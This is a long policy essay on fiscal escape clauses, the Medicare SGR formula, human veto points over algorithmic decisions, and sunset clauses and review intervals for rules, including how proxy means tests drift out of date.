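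Spain may continue to exceed the limit after the clause's end date in 2028 to pay for equipment it ordered before then, as long as it stays within the ceiling. The Commission estimates that full use of the clause would raise Spain's deficit in 2028 by 1.1% of GDP and its debt by 1.5%, and would probably require further savings afterwards.

The condition for activating the clause was also applied loosely. Spain's defence spending had risen by only about 0.1% of GDP between 2024 and 2025. The recommendation still finds a major effect on public finances, partly by treating the government's own commitment to meet NATO targets in later years as evidence of an emergency.

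In February 2026, Austria became the 17th country authorised to activate the Stability Pact's national escape clause, according to Agence Europe's *Austria authorised to activate escape clause in Stability Pact* (2026). Spain became the 18th that June. The Commission then widened the clause to cover energy in response to the conflict in the Middle East, as Italy's finance minister, Giancarlo Giorgetti, had urged. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that he would have preferred another general suspension if the situation grew worse, with coordinated national clauses as the fallback.

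Countries may now use up to 0.3% of GDP a year, and 0.6% in total from 2026 to 2028, for measures that reduce dependence on fossil fuels. This comes out of the existing 1.5% allowance. According to *Ue*, a report by the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, only measures that governments decided on after 28 February 2026 qualify, and the Commission judges them case by case. Il Foglio's *Giorgetti outlines the plan regarding the safeguard clause* (2026) explains that governments cannot use the money for temporary relief such as fuel tax cuts. In August, Greece asked to widen its existing clause, iefimerida.gr's *Ρήτρα διαφυγής* (2026) reports.

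Italy was the 19th country to request an escape clause, according to Xinhua's *European Commission backs Italy's bid for defense, energy spending flexibility* (2026). EU finance ministers approved the request on 9 November 2026 (Di Capua, *Ok Ue all'Italia sulla clausola di flessibilità per difesa ed energia*, 2026). Every government that asked has therefore received one, 19 of the 27 member states in all. The ministers voting on each request have little reason to refuse it, since most of their own governments have the same permission.

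On the day of Italy's approval, the EU's economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, called compliance with the fiscal rules "imperative" for their credibility. The Brussels Times' *EU warns of fiscal peril as defence spending climbs* (2026) also quotes his concern about widening spreads in high-debt countries.

In *Europe's Defence Surge Will Squeeze Social Spending Once the Escape Clause Expires*, Heimberger (2026) expects the pressure on budgets to return in full after 2028. Economic growth will not cover much of the cost of defence, because a large part of the money goes on imported weapons and personnel. Heimberger considers social protection, which makes up about 40% of government spending in the EU, the most exposed item. If so, the cost will fall on pensioners and benefit claimants, who did not benefit directly from the suspension.

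### Germany's 2023 ruling

Germany's constitution limits the federal government's structural deficit, which excludes the effects of the business cycle, to 0.35% of GDP. Parliament suspended this "debt brake" during the pandemic and authorised €240 billion of borrowing for 2021. The government did not need €60 billion of it. In early 2022 a new coalition used a supplementary budget for 2021 to move that €60 billion into a climate fund for use in later years. It argued that climate investment would help the economy recover from the pandemic.

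The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the budget on 15 November 2023, after 197 opposition members of parliament challenged it. The court left parliament some discretion over how to respond to an emergency, but required it to explain how the borrowing would help overcome that particular emergency, and to explain this more fully the longer ago the emergency began. Parliament could not declare an emergency in one year and save the borrowing for later years, or amend the 2021 budget after 2021 had ended.

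The ruling also affected an energy subsidy fund that had carried over borrowing from an earlier year. In December, parliament therefore declared an emergency for 2023, after the money had already been spent. Disputes over later budgets helped bring down the coalition in November 2024. In March 2025 parliament amended the constitution, by the required two-thirds majority, to exempt defence spending above 1% of GDP from the debt brake and allow a €500 billion infrastructure fund outside it.

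Germany's constitutional court made the escape clause harder to use, but it could not keep borrowing low. It forced politicians who wanted more debt for long-term purposes to change the rule openly and find a larger majority. This was slow, and the climate fund lost money the government had planned to spend, but voters benefit because they can see what the limit now is and who changed it.

### Whether clauses preserve rules

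Supporters of escape clauses argue that in a severe crisis a government would break or repeal a rule that lacked one, and that either step is harder to reverse than a temporary suspension. The pandemic offers some support for this view, since about four-fifths of the clauses active in 2020 were no longer active in 2024.

A government can formally end a suspension and still miss the rule's target, or loosen the target before ending the suspension. Two-thirds of countries have revised their fiscal rules since the pandemic, and Acalin and colleagues find that deficits and debt are still well above the limits. It is also hard to know what would have happened without escape clauses, because almost every government borrowed heavily in 2020.

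The opposite claim, that escape clauses weaken fiscal rules, fits Japan best. The government there could renew the exception whenever it wanted, and it became normal practice. Governments that expect this have less reason to save in good years, much as firms in the ratchet effect respond to the terms they expect later. The EU's defence clause has moved some way in the same direction. It has a ceiling, but the ministers who approve its use also benefit from it, and the Commission has already added a new purpose.

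More fundamentally, the defence clause wrongly treats a lasting change as an emergency. If European governments expect to spend more on defence for decades, the problem with their spending limits is drift, and the remedy is to amend the limits or find the money elsewhere. Germany amended the limits in its own constitution in 2025. The EU clause lets governments delay the choice until 2029, when some of the ministers who signed the defence contracts will have left office.

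## Human veto points

An escape clause takes effect only when someone invokes it. Rules without an escape clause also depend on people who can refuse, and on whether they notice that something is wrong. A veto point may let someone reject a rule before it starts, stop the whole rule while it runs, or overrule a single output.

Suppose an agency's software applies a new formula that lowers housing benefit for 100,000 households. Parliament could have refused the formula, the minister can switch it off, and a caseworker can restore one household's payment.

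| | Approving the rule | Stopping the rule | Overruling one output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the power | Legislature, or a regulator it has authorised | Minister, agency head or court | Caseworker |
| What they see | Legal text, forecasts, test results | Totals, complaints, monitoring data | One person's file and the software's result |
| How long they have | Weeks or months | Hours to months, while harm continues | Often minutes |
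| If they do nothing | The old rule stays or the new one starts, depending on the procedure | The rule keeps running | The output stands |

The caseworker is often the first to see a fault, but cannot tell whether it is one odd case or one of 3,000. The minister could stop all 3,000 errors, but sees mainly totals, in which a loss of €50 a month for 3% of households barely shows. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that people who review only overall performance can oversee a large system but see individual harm late. An agency can reduce this problem by counting overrides by reason. If caseworkers normally correct the rent figure twice a week and then correct it 40 times in one week, the agency should alert someone with the power to stop the rule.

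### Approval and objection

Suppose 40 members of a 100-seat parliament support a change, 35 oppose it and 25 do not care enough to vote. The change fails if it needs 51 votes in favour, but passes if it takes effect unless 51 members vote against it. The 25 who do not vote therefore help the opponents under the first procedure and the supporters under the second.

The EU uses the objection procedure for parts of its AI Act. For example, the European Commission can amend the list of high-risk uses. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), its amendment takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either of them can extend by another three. The EU treaties require a majority of all members, 361 of 720, for Parliament to object, so a vote of 360 to 0 against an amendment would not be enough.

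The Commission's power to make these amendments lasts five years and also renews by default unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal. Either can revoke the power at any time, but this does not affect amendments already in force.

An objection procedure suits frequent technical changes, since no parliament has time to vote on each one. It works only if somebody reads the proposals. If an AI planner revised a tax schedule every month, a three-month objection period would leave members with about three overlapping proposals to study at any time. A legislature could let small changes take effect unless it objects and require approval for large ones. It would also need to limit the total change per year, because twelve monthly increases of one percentage point add up to twelve percentage points.

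### Medicare's Sustainable Growth Rate

For 18 years, US law contained a formula that cut doctors' Medicare fees unless Congress passed a law to prevent it. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, assigns a number of units to each of more than 7,000 services and pays doctors that number multiplied by a dollar amount called the conversion factor. At a conversion factor of $36, a service worth two units pays $72.

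This fixed the price of each service but not how many services doctors provided. In 1997 Congress therefore created the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR), which set a target for total spending. The target rose with doctors' costs, the number of patients, economic growth per person and changes in the law. The yearly change in fees was

$$(1+m)(1+A)-1, \qquad A = 0.75\,\frac{T-S}{S} + 0.33\,\frac{T_c-S_c}{S(1+g)}$$

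Here $m$ is the rise in doctors' costs, $T$ and $S$ are last year's target and actual spending, $T_c$ and $S_c$ are the totals since April 1996, and $g$ is the target's growth rate. The adjustment $A$ could not go below −7% or above 3%. Suppose the target was 100, actual spending was 110, the total overspend since April 1996 was 30, and $g$ was 3%. The two terms add up to about −16%, so the limit of −7% applies. If doctors' costs rose 2%, fees would fall by 5.1%.

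At first a strong economy kept the target ahead of spending. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Physician Payment Updates and the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) System* shows that fees rose by 5.5% in 2000 and 5% in 2001, more than twice as fast as costs. Growth then slowed while spending accelerated. In 2002 the formula called for a 4.8% fee cut, and Congress let it take effect.

Starting in 2003, Congress overrode every cut to Medicare physician fees scheduled under the Sustainable Growth Rate formula. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015) lists 17 override laws through April 2014, five of them for 2010 alone. The laws froze fees or raised them by up to 2.2%.

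The scheduled cuts grew because Congress never changed the target, so the extra spending from each override counted as new overspending. By 2006, recovering the accumulated overspending through fee cuts of no more than 7% a year would have taken over a decade. From then on, each override law required fees to drop afterwards to the level they would have reached without it. Suppose the formula required a 5% cut in each of two years and Congress froze a $100 fee in the first. In the second year, the fee would fall to $95 under the earlier method and to $90.25 under the new one. The actual scheduled cut was 5% for 2007, 10.1% for 2008, 21.3% for 2010 and 27.4% for 2012.

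Repeal looked expensive because official forecasts had to assume that the cuts would happen. In July 2012 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a one-year freeze would cost $18.5 billion over ten years and a ten-year freeze $273 billion. Brookings' *Three cheers for logrolling* calls such a cost a figment of budget accounting, since the cuts were so unlikely. The same objection applies to the nearly $170 billion that the Ways and Means Democrats' *Repealing and Replacing the SGR* (2015) gives for the overrides since 2003. But the estimates affected what Congress was willing to do. Health spending slowed, and by December 2013 the estimate for a ten-year freeze had fallen to $116.5 billion. In early 2015 it was $137 billion for eleven years.

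The last override expired on 31 March 2015, and a 21% cut became law the next day. Medicare may not pay electronic claims until 14 days after it receives them, which gave Congress until the middle of April. The Senate passed the repeal of the payment formula by 92 votes to 8 on 14 April, according to the AMA's *Medicare payment formula bites the dust*, and President Obama signed it two days later. The new law replaced the formula with yearly fee changes fixed in its text. The payment delay had also helped in 2010, when overrides lapsed three times. Congress acted within 15 days twice, but the third time it took 25 days and had to make the new fees retroactive.

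A rule that is always vetoed still has effects. The Medicare fee changes that Congress allowed from 2003 to 2014 add up to about 9%, while consumer prices rose by about 32%. Doctors who faced a 20% cut had reason to welcome a freeze, so the threat probably held fees down. It did much less to limit spending, because the number of services kept growing. The scheduled cuts also gave bargaining power to anyone who could delay an override. Every override law contained other provisions that raised federal spending, and the law that overrode the cuts for 2004 and 2005 also created Medicare's prescription drug benefit.

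Congress kept blocking the formula's results without repairing the formula. The formula's main design error was applying the same cut to every doctor. A doctor who ordered fewer tests lost income at once, but had too little effect on national spending to benefit noticeably. Basing revisions on group results protects people from the ratchet effect, but in a group this large it also removed each doctor's reason to order fewer tests. A legislature could require a review of any formula that it has overridden two years in a row. It could also reset the target with each override, which would stop the backlog of postponed cuts from growing but would excuse the overspending.

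### Whether reviewers catch errors

Unlike Congress, people who review individual decisions often do not know what they are overruling. In 2022 Ben Green examined 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people were mostly unable to do what the policies expected. In an earlier experiment by Green and Chen, participants read a criminal defendant's file with or without an algorithm's risk score. Those who saw the score shifted their judgments toward it, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

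Results outside the laboratory are more mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, reports that the first randomized field trial of a risk score covered 1,891 cases and found no effect. If half the cases had a score, a trial of this size would usually detect a change of about six percentage points, so judges were probably not following the score blindly. This does not prove that they caught its errors, because judges who ignored the score would have produced the same result.

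Better evidence comes from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault gave some families wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. They could see each family's records and what the caller had reported.

Overruling an algorithm can introduce new unfairness. In Kentucky, judges were more likely to overrule a recommendation of release without bail for Black defendants than for similar white ones, according to a 2019 study by the economist Alex Albright. An agency would miss this if it counted overrides without checking who benefits from them.

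Even careful reviewers can do more harm than good if the software makes few errors. Suppose it makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers correct 60 of the wrong ones but wrongly change 2% of the right ones, or 198. The number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 238. If the software could flag 500 doubtful cases that include 80 of the errors, and the same reviewers checked only those, they would correct 48 and wrongly change about 8, leaving 60 wrong decisions.

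How well a system identifies its own doubtful cases can matter more than small differences in accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. On 100,000 benefit claims, that gap would mean 9,600 extra reviews, or 2,400 hours at 15 minutes each.

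As AI improves, a human check on every output becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cautions that most such experiments use artificial tasks. They also provide little evidence about what happens when a previously accurate system suddenly develops a fault, which is when a public agency most needs someone who can stop it.

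Heavy workloads make reviewers more likely to accept what the software recommends. A caseworker with 400 decisions to approve in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, including the time to open the file. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts. Rojas would instead give AI agents minimal privileges and monitor them continuously, but an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection wanted to keep people involved.

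An agency can measure how strongly its reviewers depend on a score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, tests whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same applicant. Nobody needs to know the right decision to run this test. An agency could use it for an AI-designed benefit rule whose results vary between training runs. If caseworkers approve whichever amount they see, their review does not protect claimants from that chance variation.

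### What current law requires

Under the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*), the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* objects that the law concentrates on the firms that supply the systems, and so neglects causes of bias such as working conditions. The Act does require users of a system to choose overseers with competence, training and authority, but it sets no minimum time for a review.

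These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as assessing benefit claims, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems into line. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the delay partly by the lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and have since published one standard. EU data protection law already gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions.

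In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget set rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. This normally includes AI used for decisions about benefits. An agency must test such a system, have someone outside the development team review its impact assessment, train its operators, and provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe. Since April 2026, agencies have had to stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations, and limited pilots are exempt.

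Compliance is uneven. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security did not meet even the minimal transparency rules. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an inspector general told the Small Business Administration that it needed an AI governance board, which OMB had required by July 2025. The definition of high-impact AI also leaves room to avoid the duties. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026) describes guidance that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably does not count as high-impact.

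Most algorithmic economic rules fall outside these laws. OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that follow only human-defined rules, and the EU's AI Act has a similar exclusion. Neither would cover a formula like Robodebt's, which people wrote and ordinary software applied. An AI-designed tax schedule is harder to classify, because an AI system chooses the rates but a legislature enacts them and ordinary software applies them.

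The Department of Transportation's AI policy, dated 26 August 2026, comes closer to regulating the design of rules. When staff use AI for a final action document, a "qualified and responsible employee" must review and validate the results. The policy does not specify what the employee has to check or how long a review should take (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026). The department deletes AI prompts and outputs after seven days unless staff transfer them to official records, so a reviewer checking months later whether a leading question produced a draft may find no record of the question.

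Existing administrative law may require agencies to do more than proofread a model's draft. In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, Ascher (2026) argues that an agency must independently confirm the draft's reasoning to meet its duties to weigh evidence and answer public comments. Ascher acknowledges that no court has tested this argument.

### Blame and the conditions for a working veto

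Green also concluded in 2022 that oversight requirements make faulty algorithms look acceptable and shift responsibility to the people who operate them. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) similarly argues that a system can shape a person's attention, confidence and sense of responsibility while that person formally remains in charge.

The objection is right about the caseworker with 72 seconds. If that caseworker approves a wrong decision, the manager who set the workload is more responsible for it, yet only the caseworker's name is on the file. The objection is much weaker for the hotline staff in Allegheny County, who had their own information and used it. An agency could find out which situation it is in by planting 50 known errors among the ordinary cases. The review is a real check if reviewers catch 45 of them. If they catch only five, the agency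 should stop calling it a safeguard, and the people who designed it should answer for the result.

Reviewers need information that does not come from the system under review. A caseworker who sees only the calculated benefit can check whether it looks unusual, but needs the rent contract to find out whether it is wrong. A legislature could get independent information from a second simulation run by a separate team. Reviewers also need time to examine the evidence, so an agency with few staff should review fewer cases properly instead of hurriedly approving all of them.

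Formal authority to overrule a system is not enough if using it takes too much time or hurts a person's career. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that employees who work under speed targets should not suffer in their careers for overruling a system. If approving a result takes one minute and rejecting it takes an hour of paperwork, a caseworker who must finish 40 cases a day will reject very few.

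Finally, a veto needs an acceptable fallback. A caseworker who can reject a calculation only by stopping the payment may let a wrong amount through so that the family can pay its rent. The agency could instead continue last month's payment, or pay new claimants a provisional flat amount, and settle the difference later. The fallback should not be so comfortable that nobody fixes the underlying fault, as happened with Medicare's fee freezes. An agency could limit provisional payments to three months and require the official in charge of the formula to explain any extension.

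## Sunset clauses and scheduled renewal

Congress overrode Medicare's payment formula for twelve years without repairing it. A sunset clause prevents that kind of neglect by ending a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

The default outcome matters most in a divided legislature. Suppose 45 of 100 members want to keep a tax credit, 45 want to end it and ten stay away. Neither a bill to repeal the credit nor a bill to renew it can pass on a tied vote, so the credit survives if it is permanent and lapses if it has an end date. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) traces this argument to the First Congress. When members debated whether the first federal tariff law should expire, Elbridge Gerry warned that without an end date the president or a single chamber could block its repeal. Members adopted James Madison's proposal to include an end date.

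The US founders disagreed about how widely to use expiry dates. The Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton expected each new vote to make Congress reconsider and to alert the public if the army was growing too large. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to expire after 19 years because he believed no generation had the right to bind the next. James Madison replied that each approaching deadline would bring instability and factional bargaining. Gersen doubts Hamilton's assumption, since a temporary law may be easier to pass than a permanent one and may get a less thorough debate when it comes up for renewal.

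### What expires

Under Australia's Legislation Act 2003, most federal regulations lapse about ten years after registration. The attorney-general sends parliament a list of the regulations due to lapse 18 months ahead and can postpone a lapse by up to two years. To keep a regulation, the government normally has to make it again, which gives parliament another chance to disallow it. The Act does not cover statutes, so a fee schedule in a regulation would expire but the income tax brackets, which are set by statute, would not.

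A 1977 Texas law gives most state agencies an end date, usually every 12 years. The agency first evaluates itself. The staff of a commission of ten legislators and two members of the public then investigate it and publish recommendations. After a public hearing, the commission decides what to propose, and the legislature must pass a bill for the agency to continue. The Knee Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) distinguishes general sunset laws from clauses that end a single statute.

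Closing an agency is a poor way to correct a formula. If the office that pays a housing benefit closed, the formula would remain in law with nobody to apply it. Legislators who only want to change one percentage would hesitate to risk that, and a review of a whole agency may never examine the formula.

A duty to review a rule carries no such risk, because the rule continues even if no review takes place. Since 1980, US agencies have had to review regulations that significantly affect small businesses within ten years, but a regulation stays in force if the agency misses the deadline. The Mercatus Center's *A Sensible Sunset Review Process for Kansas* argues that such duties "often lack teeth".

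The US health department tried to enforce regular reviews in January 2021, with a rule that would have automatically ended any regulation it did not review on schedule. Critics objected that the department could not review thousands of regulations in time, and that hospitals and patients depended on many of them. The department postponed the rule before it took effect and withdrew it in 2022.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered energy and environmental agencies to give many of their regulations an end date, normally one year away for existing rules. After public comment, the agencies could extend each rule by up to five years at a time. An agency that disliked a regulation could therefore end it by doing nothing, whereas an ordinary repeal requires an explanation that courts can examine. The number of regulations that have received an end date under the order is unconfirmed.

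### How often to renew

Suppose the yearly loss from drift grows by $d$ each year, and a review costs $k$ and makes the rule fit again. If $T$ years pass between reviews, the yearly loss rises from zero to $dT$, an average of $dT/2$. Reviews cost $k/T$ a year, so the average yearly cost is

$$C(T) = \frac{dT}{2} + \frac{k}{T}$$

Lengthening the interval a little adds drift at a rate of $d/2$ and saves review costs at a rate of $k/T^2$. The two are equal at

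$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2k}{d}}$$

If a review costs 2 million and $d$ is 1 million, the best interval is two years, at a total cost of 2 million a year. Reviewing every year or every four years would cost 2.5 million a year, so a moderate misjudgment of the interval adds only 0.5 million. An eight-year interval would cost 4.25 million a year.

The formula leaves out what each revision costs everyone else, so it can give too short an interval for an AI-designed rule. If an AI planner cut the cost of a review from 2 million to 20,000, the best interval under the formula would fall to about ten weeks. But suppose each revision also costs other people 6 million in total through abandoned plans and new paperwork. Adding this to $k$ raises the best interval to four years when a review costs 2 million and to about three and a half years when it costs 20,000, so cheaper redesign makes little difference.

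Expiry adds the risk that a useful rule lapses by accident. If each renewal has a 1% chance of failing and a lapse would do 1 billion of harm, the expected loss is 10 million per renewal, and the best interval becomes six years. A review without expiry does not carry this risk, so reviews and expiry dates can follow different schedules. A legislature could require a review every four years and renewal every eight.

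### How fast a poverty test goes out of date

Few governments measure drift. Some of the best figures on it come from proxy means tests, which more than fifty low- and middle-income countries use to decide who receives benefits. Officials there often lack reliable income records, so they predict a household's spending from things they can observe, such as indoor plumbing and the number of rooms and children. They estimate the weight of each item by fitting a model to a survey of several thousand households. These tests are closer to AI-designed rules than Porto Alegre's water-meter ordinance is, although most use ordinary regression.

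*Moving targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023) used ten years of national surveys from four African countries to measure how the test's errors grow when nobody updates it. Even an up-to-date test had an error rate of 42.4%, so a programme meant for the poorest 100,000 households would miss about 42,000 of them and include the same number of better-off households instead. Each year without an update added 1.7 percentage points to the error rate. Governments typically wait five to eight years to update the test, and after eight years the programme would miss about 56,000 of the poorest households.

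A preliminary version of the study, with six countries, found the same average increase but large differences between countries. For a programme covering 30% of households, Aiken and colleagues estimated the yearly increase at 0.8 points in Tanzania and 3.9 in Uganda. A country that copied the average interval could therefore schedule renewal much too early or too late. Two earlier studies, of Bolivia and Sri Lanka, found little decay, but they covered no more than three years.

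Most of the loss came from outdated household records, which did about three times as much damage as outdated weights. Families had children, lost work or improved their homes, but the register was not updated. A legislature that studied the formula carefully and renewed it without having households visited again would leave most of the drift in place. More sophisticated models, including random forests, decayed in much the same way.

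The costs in this version allow a check on the interval formula. Updating the records costs about $13.31 per registered household, adjusted for local prices, and a new survey to retrain the model adds $3.33. If the programme pays an average of $250 a year per registered household, an extra 1.7% of spending goes to the wrong people each year, or $4.25. The formula then gives

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 16.64}{4.25}} \approx 2.8 \text{ years}$$

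Aiken and colleagues simulated 100 combinations of update intervals. They recommend updating every one to two years for the largest programmes, every two to four years for those that pay $80 to $250, and every six to ten years for smaller ones. The interval for the largest programmes is short partly because accuracy falls faster at first in their model. These recommendations consider only money that goes to the wrong households. When the calculation also included how much the money mattered to poor families, it favoured even more frequent updates.

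*A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) cites evidence from Burkina Faso that both proxy means tests and communities' own rankings of their poorest members become less accurate over time. The paper recommends combining new data with information from the old model, whereas most agencies start from scratch.

A fixed interval also helps little in a sudden crisis. When incomes collapse, families still have the same house and the same education, so the model predicts no change in poverty. The World Bank reports that this failure affects every type of model, because the shock doesn't change their inputs. A government would need a trigger tied to prices or harvests as well as a renewal date.

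### Investment, bargaining and accidental lapse

Renewal dates can stop people from investing even when renewal is likely. The US tax credit for wind power paid producers a set amount per kilowatt-hour for ten years, but only for turbines that started up before the credit's end date. Congress let the credit lapse at the end of 1999, 2001 and 2003, and revived it each time. By the industry's count, new installations fell by 93% in 2000, 73% in 2002 and 77% in 2004. Turbines already running kept the credit, so Congress had broken no promise to earlier investors, but the lapses made new projects too risky to order.

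Deadlines also create regular occasions for lobbying. Suppose a tax break is worth 1 million a year to an industry, and the industry values each year's benefit at 90% of the previous year's. By Gersen's method, a permanent tax break is worth 10 million today and a three-year one only 2.71 million. The industry would spend less to obtain the temporary version, but it has to seek renewal every three years, and legislators can ask for something in return each time.

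Legislators can also use the deadline against each other. In 2017 the Texas legislature had to renew five licensing boards, including the one that licenses doctors. Dan Patrick, who presided over the state senate, held up the renewal bill to force a special session on property taxes and on which public toilets transgender people could use. The dispute had nothing to do with how the boards worked, and nobody involved wanted to stop licensing doctors. The governor called the session and the boards survived, but neither of Patrick's bills on those two subjects passed.

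Sometimes a dispute over unrelated provisions ends a rule that almost everyone supports. In July 2011 Congress could not agree on subsidies for rural airports and rules for airline union elections, so the law authorising the 7.5% tax on air tickets expired. The government lost roughly $30 million a day for two weeks. Most airlines raised their fares by the amount of the tax, so passengers gained little. If a benefit had expired in the same way, claimants would have been left without money.

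### What renewals have achieved

The US tax cuts of 2017 had end dates for budgetary reasons. Republicans passed them through a procedure that lets the Senate act by simple majority but forbids adding to deficits beyond the budget period. Twenty-three sections that lowered individual income taxes were due to expire at the end of 2025. Underhill and Ayres (2022) report in *Sunsets Are for Suckers* that the law's official cost was $1.5 trillion over ten years. A budget watchdog, which expected Congress to extend the cuts, put the cost at $2.2 trillion without the end dates.

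On 4 July 2025, six months before the 2017 individual tax cuts were due to expire, President Trump signed a law that made most of them permanent. The end dates had lowered the estimated cost of the cuts in 2017, but in 2025 the Senate compared the law with a future in which the cuts continued anyway, so extending them appeared to cost nothing. The Congressional Budget Office, which assumed that they would otherwise expire, estimated that the whole law would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. The end dates did force a vote, but members who voted no would have been voting to raise most people's taxes. The same law created deductions for tips and overtime that expire after 2028.

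State sunset laws have a mixed record. Colorado passed one of the first in 1976, and about half the states soon had one. By 1982 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi thought they had abolished only trivial regulations that would probably have gone anyway. Underhill and Ayres cite a 1990 survey in which twelve states had stopped their reviews because of cost, heavy lobbying, few closures and little public interest. Yet the Mercatus Center reports that by 2014 only three states had never had a sunset law and five had repealed theirs. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, a study of all fifty states, found sunset provisions the most effective way to reduce the amount of regulation, which does not necessarily improve its quality.

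Quandt and Jones (2026) make a much larger claim in *An Iridescent Sunset*. Using data from 1963 to 2021, they compared states that adopted sunset provisions with other states, before and after adoption, and estimated that the provisions raised GDP per person by $14,000, or 59.8%. Quandt's summary, the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, reports a gain of about 27%, or $9,000, within ten years, and a smaller gain when poorly matched states are left out. Quandt is chief economist of the Cicero Institute, which promotes reforms of this kind.

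Neither figure is believable as the effect of a review procedure. A state growing 2% a year would have to grow about 4.5% a year instead, for a decade, to end up 27% richer than it otherwise would have been. Other events could easily explain such a difference. Alaska, for example, adopted a sunset law in 1977, the year oil began to flow through its pipeline.

Quandt and Jones also used a stricter method, which compares each state with a blend of other states that had followed the same path before the law. Only Tennessee showed a robust gain, of $3,000 per person. The Cicero Institute's *New Research* attributes this to Tennessee's unusually strict system, under which new regulations expire within a year unless the legislature renews them. But car makers were also expanding in Tennessee at the time. The legislature also usually renews most regulations together in a single yearly bill, and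 a vote on hundreds of rules at once seems unlikely to have transformed the state's economy.

Idaho had a similar yearly bill until 2019, when its two chambers disagreed over their powers to reject regulations and adjourned without passing it. More than 8,000 pages of rules lapsed on 1 July. The governor had agencies reissue the rules they wanted to keep, and by the end of the year Idaho had cut or simplified about three-quarters of its regulations, by the state's own count. The accidental lapse led to a thorough review, which years of routine renewal had not produced. It also let the governor and agencies decide which rules to keep, even though the system was meant to require the legislature's approval.

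Bar-Siman-Tov's *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance* reports that most of the temporary laws studied in Israel have expired, contrary to the common view that such laws become permanent. It also reports that temporary laws rose from 3.49% of all Israeli legislation in the first parliament to 15.41% in the nineteenth. The study found little connection in practice between these laws and the careful experiments that scholars associate with them. Bar-Siman-Tov told Shomrim, in *The political turmoil*, that some temporary laws serve mainly to settle disagreements within the government.

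### Easier to pass

Time limits may help bills become law. Underhill and Ayres report that in a random sample of 1,025 bills from the US Congress of 2007 to 2009, 13% of those with a time limit passed, compared with 5% of the others. The raw gap is a poor measure of the effect of time limits, because yearly spending bills have them and Congress has to pass some version of those bills. Underhill and Ayres tried to correct for such differences with a statistical model and still estimated that adding a sunset clause raised a bill's chances of passing by about 60%.

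Underhill and Ayres tested whether sunset clauses change people's minds. In 2019 they recruited 1,639 American adults online and showed each one a proposed law on drug overdoses or Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The proposal was liberal, neutral or conservative. It had no end date, expired after five years unless Congress renewed it, or expired after five years unless the health department certified that it had worked.

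Neither kind of end date changed support overall. Both made liberals more favourable to conservative laws, but conservatives did not become more favourable to liberal ones. The study's design could explain this difference, because liberals in the sample cared more about the goals of improving Medicaid patients' health and preventing overdose deaths. Underhill and Ayres also ran many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and their participants were not legislators.

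People who read that a law had an end date thought Congress was less likely to keep it if it did not work, a simpler result that matters more for economic rules. The 2017 tax cuts suggest that this confidence can be misplaced. If an end date reassures doubters, a legislature may examine a formula less carefully when adopting it and then renew it out of habit. Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit, in *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation*, argue that legislators should not use end dates merely to overcome opposition.

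### Making the threat credible

The Archbridge Institute's summary recommends that every renewal require a legislative vote, with no automatic extensions, and that reviews be staggered. Staggering makes the work feasible, since a legislature with 300 formulas and a six-year interval would review 50 a year, or about one a week. It could still renew uncontroversial formulas together, as long as any formula with large measured drift or frequent overrides got a separate vote.

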